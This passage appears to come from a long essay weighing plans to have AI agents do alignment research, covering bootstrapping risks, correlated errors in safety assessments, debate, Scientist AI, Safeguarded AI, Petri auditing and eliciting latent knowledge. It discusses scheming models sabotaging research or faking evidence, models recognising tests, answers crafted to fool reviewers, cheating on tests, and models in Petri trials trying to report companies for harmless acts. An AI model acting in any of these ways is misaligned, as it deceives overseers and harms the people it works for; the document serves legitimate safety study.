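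Every handover in the chain also has to work. If each one independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is 77%. At 99% each, the chance is 95%. Supporters can reply that handovers may become more reliable because later generations will be better at alignment research, but the models those generations have to align will also be harder to understand. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that the companies would be using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty.

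The same agents can also speed up work on making AI more capable. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises the possibility that they will make AI dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. Leike replied that companies would automate capabilities research anyway, and that the alignment team can use the current model during the months it takes to train a new one. He also expected alignment to gain more from automation because it is the smaller field.

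Whether automated researchers increase alignment's share of research effort depends on who gets the computing power. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment. If each group gets agents that do the work of 10,000 people, the ratio of effort falls from 10 to 1 to almost 1 to 1. If each person gets 100 agents instead, it stays at 10 to 1. Leike's argument therefore requires companies to give alignment a much larger share of computing power than it has now.

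### What the plan would cost

If aligning a superintelligence counts as one instance, building the AI researcher is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more effort on that instance than it takes to build. In the break-even formula, this means p(s − u − v) must exceed B, where p is the chance of success, s is the effort of solving alignment directly, u and v are the effort of using the AI researcher and of checking its work, and B is the effort of building it.

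Carlsmith points out that nobody should build an AI just to fold their own laundry. Building a helper first makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and building it is much easier than doing the whole task. In the formula, this means s is large compared with both u + v and B. Carlsmith thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions.

An invented example shows how much depends on B and v. Suppose people would need 5,000 researcher-years to solve alignment directly, and running and directing the AI researcher would take the equivalent of 200.

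| Situation | Cost to build | Cost to check | Saving before building cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built only for alignment | 20,000 | 500 | 4,300 | Never pays |
| Companies build it anyway | 500 | 500 | 4,300 | 12% |
| Built anyway, but its work is hard to check | 500 | 4,000 | 800 | 63% |

Companies are building general AI researchers for reasons other than alignment. OpenAI's target for building one is 2028, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that could lead to AI systems that design their own successors. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that running alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as running experiments to make AI more capable. Alignment researchers may therefore only need to make the system trustworthy and adapt it to their work. This could still take considerable effort, since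 alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train on.

Once somebody else covers most of B, the comparison depends mainly on how much effort it takes to direct the AI and check its work. OpenAI says its agents still need a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. Neither the table nor the original formula includes the harm done if people rely on faulty research without noticing the faults.

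Alignment is also not entirely a single instance, because bootstrapping divides it into a series of models to align, and the same tools may work on several of them. But there might be only five or ten such models, whereas FORTRAN needed 108 programs to break even.

Time may matter more than total cost. Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up capabilities research while alignment still depends on slow and scarce human labour. People might then be able to solve alignment directly, but not soon enough. That would make s effectively infinite, so the plan would be worth trying even if the AI researcher were expensive to build and use. Slowing AI development would give people more time, and Pachocki favours both this and automating alignment research. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) says Pachocki doesn't fully resolve the tension between calling for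 a slowdown and arguing that defence against dangerous AI requires more powerful AI.

### Which premises have precedents

Earlier general solvers support the premise about cheap copies most strongly, since OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. That result also supports the premise that AI can discover what people could, at least in mathematics. But a computer could check that proof line by line, and no such check exists for the claim that a superintelligence is aligned.

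Some parts of alignment research do have usable tests. Leike lists several, including the automated audits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. This work resembles compiler testing or a Kaggle competition. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes it from conceptual research, which includes deciding what to measure and has no reliable signal of progress.

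There is less precedent for the idea that a capable researcher will be easy to align because its job is narrow. FlashFill succeeded because Gulwani could omit anything from its language that made the search difficult. But an alignment researcher has to understand deception, human psychology and computer security, which are also the subjects that would help it most if it turned against its developers.

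The nearest comparison to each generation of AI aligning the next is moving learned optimisers from small training jobs to much larger ones. VeLO failed at this, but the less ambitious Celo2 succeeded, so methods developed on weaker systems can work on stronger ones. However, people learned this by measuring the error on the larger job, and a model that deceives its developers may not give them an accurate measurement.

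### Can an AI learn research taste?

*Research taste* is the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing. It is hard to train because a research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, and alignment experts disagree about which directions are good. Leike accepts that taste could limit automation and suggests several ways around the problem.

One option is to train models on examples of good taste, which would have to come from people. A comment under Leike's 2022 post makes the related point that doing a lot of alignment research by hand is a good way to learn how to automate it.

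Another approach is to have agents try a very large number of ideas, including many that a researcher with better taste would reject, and then filter the results. But a filter can miss good candidates, as o1-ioi's selection procedure did, and contest programs are much easier to judge than ideas about alignment. Leike would have the models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication can show that a result is real, but not that it matters for superintelligence.

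Leike's last answer is that automation would be very useful even if people kept making all the decisions that need taste, because those decisions take up only a small part of their time. If that part is 5%, automating everything else could raise output as much as 20-fold. People would then have to make 20 times as many of these decisions in the same period, or let AI make some of them.

Leike also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for better ways to supervise hard tasks with no clear test of success and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the tasks of this kind it has labelled answers for don't benefit from extra reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to the research the plan would hand over to AI.

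## The case that alignment is the research such a system does least reliably

The lack of progress Leike describes on hard tasks with no clear test of success may be a bigger problem for the plan than he suggests. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that honest AI agents could do a great deal of alignment research that satisfies every reviewer and still lead a company to release a misaligned model. Their argument does not require the agents to be *scheming*, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

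Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could fail while people believe it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways it could fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or the research might not find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

### What the research has to deliver

Each round of bootstrapping has to end with what Bowkis and colleagues call an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It might be a long formal document or one person's judgement. The company can release the agent safely only if the estimate shows a low risk and is calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 models rated 99% safe are safe.

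Nobody can measure this probability directly. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, benchmark it and adjust the training. For a comparable test, an alignment team would have to put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it did. So the team measures substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well those results predict the new model's behaviour in real use.

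That decision is a *hard-to-check task*, meaning that it has no clear test of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A model can still learn from people's answers when only the first condition holds. For example, there is no exact rule for whether a photograph shows a bus, but people almost always get it right. When people's answers are wrong in a consistent way, a model that learns from them learns the mistakes too.

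Combining many results into one assessment and choosing which research to pursue are also hard to check. Routine work involves smaller judgements of the same kind. An agent that tries to provoke another model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the response. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* points out that even writing code involves dozens of such choices, such as what to plot, which are too many for people to check them all. This is a problem for Leike's suggestion that people could keep the decisions that need taste and automate the rest, because the two are hard to separate.

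### Ten studies with one shared mistake

An assessment can go wrong because a study's conclusion is false, or because whoever combines the studies treats them as more independent than they are, even if the uncertainty stated in each study is correct.

Suppose that ten studies each find that a new model is not scheming, and that each study has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a scheming model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make every one of them clear a scheming model. The chance that all ten would clear a scheming model is then at least 5%, and more studies of the same kind can't reduce it below that.

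| Number of studies | Chance that all clear a scheming model, if errors are independent | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Suppose the team initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was scheming, and that the studies never flag a model that isn't. Ten independent studies that found no scheming would reduce that chance to about one in 40 billion. If the studies might share the assumption, ten would reduce it only to about 1.2%, compared with 1.5% after the first two.

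Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that depend on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Other links are harder to see, and a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them look connected. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that relied on this being impossible would fail at the same time.

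Fewer studies would be easier to combine, but if an agent picks the ones that matter most, the assessment depends on that choice, which is just as hard to check. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes map how their evidence fits together as a network of probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, although the map can include only links that somebody has thought of.

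### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research has many of the same faults. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Psychologists have been slower to correct their mistakes because their hypotheses are harder to test. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes and corrects the error. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

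Since people make these errors too, the case against automation depends on AI doing worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to spot:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. The training removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so information might leak in ways no reviewer would think to check.
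3. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can. That gives reviewers less time for each study and more possible links between studies to consider.
5. A method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These reasons are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, though they cite models that oversell unfinished work or cheat on tests. The fifth reason is also weak as long as the agents are only about as good as human researchers.

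The third reason seems the strongest, because it follows from the plan's main attraction, that one good researcher can become thousands. Replicating results repeatedly, as Leike suggests, would catch accidental errors, but copies of the same model may make the same error of judgement every time. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but those models are trained on much of the same text by similar methods.

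### Does the plan assume what it is meant to supply?

A common objection is that the plan is circular. People want an AI researcher because they don't know how to align advanced AI, but they can't trust its research unless they have already aligned it.

Carlsmith answers that building a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability is a different problem from aligning a superintelligence. People may be able to solve the first without knowing how to solve the second, just as they can build an AI that does physics without making many discoveries in physics themselves. On this view, the plan is closer to a proof by induction than to a circular argument. The base case is that the first agent isn't scheming, and the inductive step is that an agent that isn't scheming can help people judge its successor correctly.

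Bowkis and colleagues deny that the inductive step follows, because an agent can be honest and still help to produce a bad assessment. The inductive hypothesis is too weak, as it was for the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. They therefore require that if the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate the chance that people can judge that agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it. Strengthening the claim made the proof about the sum easy, but here it gives people another hard judgement to make at every step.

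The number of steps matters too. As a second illustration, extend the earlier chain from five handovers to ten, with the same independent 95% chance that people judge each one correctly. The chance that they judge them all correctly falls from 77% to about 60%. Shared causes of error actually improve these odds. If one method of judging is either right every time or wrong every time, with a 95% chance of being right, then all ten judgements are right with probability 0.95. (Some wrong judgements also only cost time, because people reject a model that was safe.)

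Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people can learn from weak systems by trial and error, but that the first misaligned system able to kill everyone will do so, leaving no second try. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited attempts.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check the help they get. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns to exploit those errors. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, he says, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that area. A plan powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI would depend on facts that people don't know. According to the text MIRI now publishes, people in the field of AI safety can't recognise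 real progress, and a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise. If that is true, so would a million extra AI researchers.

Leike's plan avoids part of this argument because the AI would write research for people to read rather than carry out a plan in the world. Research can be new to people and still checkable, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was. Besides the automated audits, Leike's measurable proxies for progress include how much of a strong model's ability researchers bring out when they train it with a weaker supervisor. Where no measure exists, he would write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it was hard to game.

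But the proxies are reliable only while people understand what they measure. Leike accepts that aligning models whose actions people can't follow would be like improving a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will eventually propose their own measures. A flawed measure would affect all later research that optimised against it.

### Can people commission research they could not do?

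John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main weakness is the people who would use the AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and the expert cannot get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth believes people who outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves tend to end up like this client. They don't know what to ask for, can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, and can't improve by trial and error because they don't notice when the result is wrong.

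In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with a plan's outcome. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss decides that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. The researchers were right about the model, but its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

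The remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject themselves, especially the hard parts of aligning AI much smarter than people. Wentworth thinks even partial knowledge would help. This does not rule out Leike's plan, since his clients would be alignment researchers, but it means the plan can't replace human work on the hardest questions.

Leike relies on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Wentworth had already disputed this in the discussion under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, arguing that an AI trained to impress reviewers will find proposals that fool them. Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would impress a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system choosing at random among the impressive proposals would find a working one about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and selecting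 for still more impressive proposals would not help.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the same counting argument would apply to proposals written by people. The relevant question, in his view, is whether it is easier to fool a reviewer or to do good work. Fooling the reviewer is easier in a short review, but he thought good work would quickly become easier in a long one with well-informed critics looking for flaws. Wentworth answered that people can observe their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust how they reached a proposal. An AI that reasons very differently might find it easier to fake a human line of reasoning than to follow one.

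Leike added that reviewers can reject many good proposals, because computing power can supply more, but must not accept a bad one. He doubted that people could meet this standard unaided, and was more optimistic about people with AI assistants.

His best evidence, given in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share biases, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

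Leike's stronger point in the same essay is that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, then people can't solve the problem by themselves either, because whoever found the solution could not convince anyone else. This is a good reply to the claim that evaluation is hopeless. But Wentworth and Bowkis and colleagues can make a weaker claim, that AI-written research is harder to evaluate than human research. People reviewing a colleague's paper can usually assume that its mistakes are honest and that nobody has selected them for being hard to notice.

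A commenter under the 2022 post points out that evaluation can also take a lot of preparation. Cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks a cipher has to resist, and the commenter guesses that designing AES, today's standard cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much effort. In the break-even formula, checking one answer may take little effort only because a whole field has already done the work of learning how, and alignment researchers haven't finished that work.

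### Starting with research that experiments can test

The seriousness of these objections depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them. In the first, people only check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model cheats on tests. The second resembles biology or physics, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with new ones. The third is *conceptual research*, which people can only think and argue about because no experiment or formal proof can settle it. Philosophy is conceptual research in this sense, and so is an alignment proposal that no existing model is advanced enough to try out. Relativity would not count, because physicists could test its predictions.

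Carlsmith thinks people are good at judging experimental science and much worse at judging conceptual research, so he would automate experimental alignment research first. Conditions for experiments are unusually good in that field because researchers can look inside a model and rerun it as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

The agents would then work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could test whether physicists from other fields can use a model to reach recent string theory results that the model has never seen.

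People can also judge research partly by how it was produced. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented so much detail. Similarly, evidence about what an AI is trying to do can partly make up for the difficulty of judging its work. But a superintelligence could invent that much detail, and a scheming model could fake the evidence about its aims.

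Carlsmith's sequence avoids the circle only if people can do whatever conceptual work is necessary before they have an AI they trust to do it. He is cautiously optimistic that they can. But he accepts that a safety case for the AI that does the research is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to make this overall safety assessment without much new conceptual research, while Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could contain serious undetected errors.

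### Training agents for work that people cannot mark

If people can't grade the work reliably and can't wait for its mistakes to show, agents have to do it well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues examine two ways to train them to do that.

One is *generalisation*, which means training agents on checkable tasks and relying on transfer to hard-to-check ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. Carlsmith suggests a way to gather evidence about such transfer. If people can mark problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result as a guide to the third.

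Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent trained to predict honesty tests may learn only what those tests measure, and that nobody can confirm that what it learns transfers to a task people can't mark. Models already write well, which is also a matter of judgement, but this offers little reassurance because people are good at judging writing, so developers could train for it directly. Leike is also wary of generalisation, and in 2022 he described relying on it without evaluating the results as "flying blind". A detailed theory of how models generalise would help, but none exists yet.

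The other approach is to improve the supervision, usually by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. In a *debate*, for instance, two AIs argue about a piece of research until they narrow their disagreement to a single step that a person can judge. Researchers call these methods *scalable oversight*.

Some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Splitting the problem helps as long as each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

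Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. Debate treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so if every step is right, the conclusion is right. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so people could judge all ten studies in the first illustration correctly and still reach the wrong total. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method handles this satisfactorily.

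They propose several experiments. In one, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies and is scored on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer links to consider. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could also test methods of supervision on questions that only experts can answer, or on research finished after a model's training data ends. Most of these experiments need problems with known answers, so a method that did well on them would still have to generalise to problems whose answers nobody can check.

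## Narrower tools and direct theories of alignment

People who doubt that AI agents can be trusted with alignment research have two main alternatives. One is to build less general systems, which leave less to align and are easier to check. The other is to solve alignment in general by finding a training method that would work on any model.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) that people should look at how developers produce AI systems and at the services those systems provide by performing tasks. Most early writing about superintelligence had instead imagined a single mind pursuing goals. In Drexler's model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, a growing collection of services could automate any human task, including AI research, and agents would be an optional product.

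This narrows each system's job. A translation service finishes when it delivers the translation, and people can test it on translations alone. Alignment research could work the same way, with one service finding relevant papers, another writing code and a third looking for errors, while people decide what to do next. Leike similarly suggests giving an AI researcher small tasks.

However, developers have mostly not built their services separately. Drexler wrote before large pretrained models took over so many tasks, and in 2026 a coding service and a medical one may be the same model with different instructions. If a service and its reviewer are copies of one model, they are likely to miss the same errors, and a hidden goal in one would probably be in the other too. Some division of labour survives, since general agents call on AlphaFold and Stockfish. But customers also want agents that finish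 a whole job without a person carrying results between services, and a company that sells only separate services may lose those customers.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, favors AI that has general knowledge but no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" of this kind, which would explain and predict but have little ability to act. It could help human researchers, including AI safety researchers, and judge the actions that other AI agents propose.

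Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace misalignment to goals that models pick up without anyone intending it. A model that learns to imitate human text may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people then teaches it to choose answers for their effects. The design tries to avoid both in three stages:

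1. **Prepare the data.** Suppose a company's press release says that a drug lowers blood pressure. The system records that the company *said* so, which is true whether or not the drug works. "The drug lowers blood pressure" becomes a separate statement, whose truth the system has to estimate.
2. **Train a Predictor.** The Predictor learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given all the recorded evidence. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. If developers later record those results, they can use them only as ordinary data in a new training run.
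3. **Check each answer before release.** A guardrail asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

For example, suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system withholds an answer and 3% if the system releases it. The odds are then about 0.010 and 0.031, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

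This design makes plans and estimates easier to check. People can ask directly about a plan's consequences, and the Predictor can show the intermediate statements behind its estimate, with a probability for each.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof groups possible Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the proof does not supply real ones.

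The case for a small R is that serious harm would require the Predictor to make coordinated underestimates of danger on many related questions, which a random Predictor would almost never do. But a single hidden goal could cause all of those errors at once, just as one false assumption could spoil ten safety studies, so the argument also needs C to be small. Bengio and colleagues think it will be because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, which is a reasonable argument but not a measurement of C.

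The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also lack a complete algorithm for preparing the data, and the rest of the design depends on it. In September 2026 LawZero (2026), Bengio's non-profit organisation, announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to develop the system. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

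A Scientist AI might lose to ordinary agents in the market, because most companies want AI to do work as well as make predictions. The design also rules out rewarding the Predictor for its effects on the world, which is a direct way to train a useful agent. Bengio and colleagues would supply any necessary agency through separate code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would check that code's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of such code proposing a software patch, and treats the Predictor as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls. Giving the code more freedom to act makes the whole system more useful, but the guarantee about the Predictor then covers less of what the system does.

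### Safeguarded AI

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) restricts a system to actions that someone can prove are safe. The proof needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a *certificate* that the system meets the specification within the model. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check it.

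Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres and starts at 5 metres or less. Each hour a controller drains a fifth of the water, and then 1 metre flows in, so a level of x becomes 0.8x + 1. If x is at most 5, the next level is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. By induction, the level at the end of each hour is at most 5 metres, so "the level is at most 5" is a certificate that the tank never overflows.

The proof is only as reliable as the model. If the model leaves out a storm that raises the inflow to 3 metres an hour, a tank that starts at 5 metres reaches 7, 8.6, 9.9 and then 10.9 metres, and overflows in the fourth hour even though the mathematics was correct. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the programme's director, accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Checking them is manageable for a tank, but a system that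 does alignment research would need a specification of "not deceptive", which nobody knows how to write.

The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks for them. Part of the money was meant for specialised AI that could use the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, cancelled that part in 2025 because general models were improving so fast. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that a dedicated machine-learning team had become much less valuable, since general models would probably soon have many of the abilities it would develop. So a programme founded on narrow guarantees put the £18 million into its mathematical tools and decided to wait for better general models.

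Ammann says international agreement on a gatekeeper also became less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available proved false. The objection that unrestricted systems would outcompete restricted ones has so far held for the gatekeeper.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This work has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Secure software could help contain a misaligned AI, but it would not make the AI aligned.

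### Petri and automated auditing

Some narrow tools are already in use. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program for testing how AI models behave. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a model discovering that its employer is hiding a fraud. An AI auditor then plays the people involved and simulates any software the model tries to use. Another AI scores each conversation for deception and other faults, so the researcher can read the worst cases first.

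Petri automates one job, finding bad behaviour in conversations, and people can check its findings by reading the conversations. In Anthropic's first trial, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anyone who reads such a conversation can see that the model overreacted.

A clean result is harder to interpret. The auditor may not have tried the right situation, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Petri is therefore too weak to show that a model is safe, although some experiments in 2026 use its scores to measure progress. It is unlikely to be outcompeted, because it runs on general models, so its auditor can improve as they do.

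### Eliciting latent knowledge

None of these tools can guarantee that a model's reports include all of its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their Predictor could hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations, and that they have only partly solved this problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) tries to solve it for any model. This is the second alternative to building an AI researcher, which is to work directly on a general solution to a central part of alignment.

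Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

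The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply right answers only for situations they understand, so the developers train on those and hope that the AI stays honest in harder ones. But this training could produce either a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

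| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | No | Yes |

The training data includes only the first two situations, in which the honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people sometimes label a video wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in relying on training to transfer to hard-to-check tasks.

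Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the AI, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which it would produce a dishonest answer. If the case holds up, the builder has to try again. The first rounds go roughly like this:

1. **Proposal:** a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching and then labels the video truthfully. If there are 100 flaws in the camera's software and the operator uses number 9, an observer who thinks of only three others will probably miss it. An AI that imitates the observer then gets the answer wrong in training.
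   **Counterexample:** the AI could imitate a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. It would still be fooled by tampering that relies on physics no person understands.
2. **Proposal:** AI assistants teach people the missing physics, so that they can label those cases too.
   **Counterexample:** teaching people everything the AI knows might take far more computation than training the AI did. Developers who used this method would then fall behind those who didn't.
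3. **Proposal:** search directly for the description of the world that helps people to predict the videos best.
   **Counterexample:** the best description might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond or a thief, so they couldn't use it to label anything.

Christiano and colleagues then considered ways to make training prefer the direct translator even when both fit the data, for example by favouring whichever takes less computation. None of these worked in every case, though several seemed promising.

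### Why the worst case can be easier

To know whether a training method will align next year's model, developers have to predict what that model will learn and how it will behave in new situations. Christiano asks instead whether there is *any* plausible story in which the method produces a model that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. In *My research methodology*, he accepts that this is a much higher bar, since a method that clears it has to work for every plausible model. But he gives three reasons why such a method might be easier to find:

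- Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice.
- The method has to work even in simple or extreme cases, so researchers can reason about those and ignore the messy details of real networks.
- Researchers don't need to know what future AI will look like, or how soon it will arrive.

As in Pólya's inventor's paradox, the harder demand lets people drop details that get in the way. A single counterexample can rule out a whole class of methods, and researchers can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, not a proof of safety.

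The usual alternative is to test each model, change the training to fix any failures found, and test again. This gives developers evidence about real systems, and Leike reports that it has worked well on Anthropic's models. But it removes only the failures that people can see, and in the vault example, both ways of answering pass every test that people know how to grade. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

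Christiano would do both kinds of work in parallel. He gives roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only experiments matter. Even a method that works in theory would need far more practical work than theoretical work before anyone could rely on it.

### Does the worst case have a solution?

Many people tell Christiano that he has set himself an impossible task, because any training method will fail under some conditions. Perhaps no alignment method works for all possible minds, by analogy with the no-free-lunch theorems.

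Christiano's answer is to consider only plausible failures. One of his failure stories involved an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. He rejected the original version because the computer would have had to simulate itself, but a more realistic version had the same problem. If a failure contradicts something people know about the world, he can add that fact as an assumption and continue. But "plausible" has no exact definition, so a method may seem impossible only because the stories are too far-fetched. A method may also seem to work only because nobody has thought of a plausible story in which it fails.

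Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure at 25–50%. In the report on latent knowledge, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case. A failed attempt could still be useful, because in his experience people who can't solve a theoretical problem can often explain what makes it hard. If a simple case defeated every known method, developers would also know what to watch for in real models.

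General AI might help with this research too. Christiano and colleagues suggest that doing more of the theory now would make it easier to hand over to AI later. But unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, this one has no exact statement, because they have no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. Until someone supplies one, a computer can't check whether a proposed solution works.

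## How AI researchers have performed on alignment tasks so far

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators ran two large experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems that already have an exact measure of success. The theory of undetected errors is about hard-to-check tasks, so good scores on these problems can't refute it. But the experiments provide evidence about whether agents can find methods that work elsewhere, and how often they cheat.

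### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and researchers use those labels to train a stronger model. If the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak model. Researchers want it to do as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

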